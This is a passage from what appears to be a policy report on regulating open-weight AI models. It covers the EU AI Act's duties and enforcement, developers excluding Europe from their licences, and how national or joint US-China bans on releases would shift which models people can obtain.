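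The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, three days before OpenAI published gpt-oss. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines in August 2026. As of early December 2026, it is too soon to know whether the Commission will accept a careful assessment before release as enough for an open model, or will demand continuing control that the developer cannot provide. Demanding such control would make it unlawful to publish near-frontier weights in the EU, even though no law explicitly prohibits it.

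Some developers may respond by excluding Europe from their licences. MiniMax excluded the EU from the licence for its video model, and Meta excluded European companies from the licence for Llama 4. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market can become responsible for the developer's duties. That discourages businesses from using the model, though individuals in Europe can still download it.

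CFG would prefer rules designed for open weights, which would allow more openness for models that have passed stronger safety tests. Approved researchers could get access to the most dangerous models without a public release. This would let some work on those models continue, but it would not count as open-weight release under this report's definition.

### What a ban in one place would achieve

If the United States had banned its developers from publishing weights, the best open-weight model in early December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it had instead banned Americans from using Chinese models, those who complied would have had to use Amazon Ergo, which was almost three months behind, while attackers who ignored the ban could have kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro.

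An American ban on open-weight releases would have a different effect if American developers led. In mid-2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was the strongest open-weight model, a ban would have made the best model available for download less capable. Similarly, banning the release of a future American model that was average overall but far better than Chinese models at biology would lower the biology capability available for download.

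Restrictions also push users to models from other countries. The day after Commerce acted against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could run regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. The order made that advertisement more persuasive, though it did not cause the release, since Z.ai must have already finished the model. Just Security reports that Chinese models already accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and expects limits on American releases to increase their use worldwide.

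Amodei says that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. If only the United States tested models before release, a developer in China could publish a model like one that an American company had held back. Amodei thinks the Chinese government might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten China too. A national rule could still buy time or make an international agreement easier to reach.

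Even if the United States and China acted together to stop near-frontier open-weight releases, the releases might not end immediately. CFG estimates that France's Mistral is 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, which is barely close enough to count as near-frontier. Mistral would then probably have the best new open-weight model in the world, and whether it could release the next one would depend on how the European Commission interpreted the AI Act.
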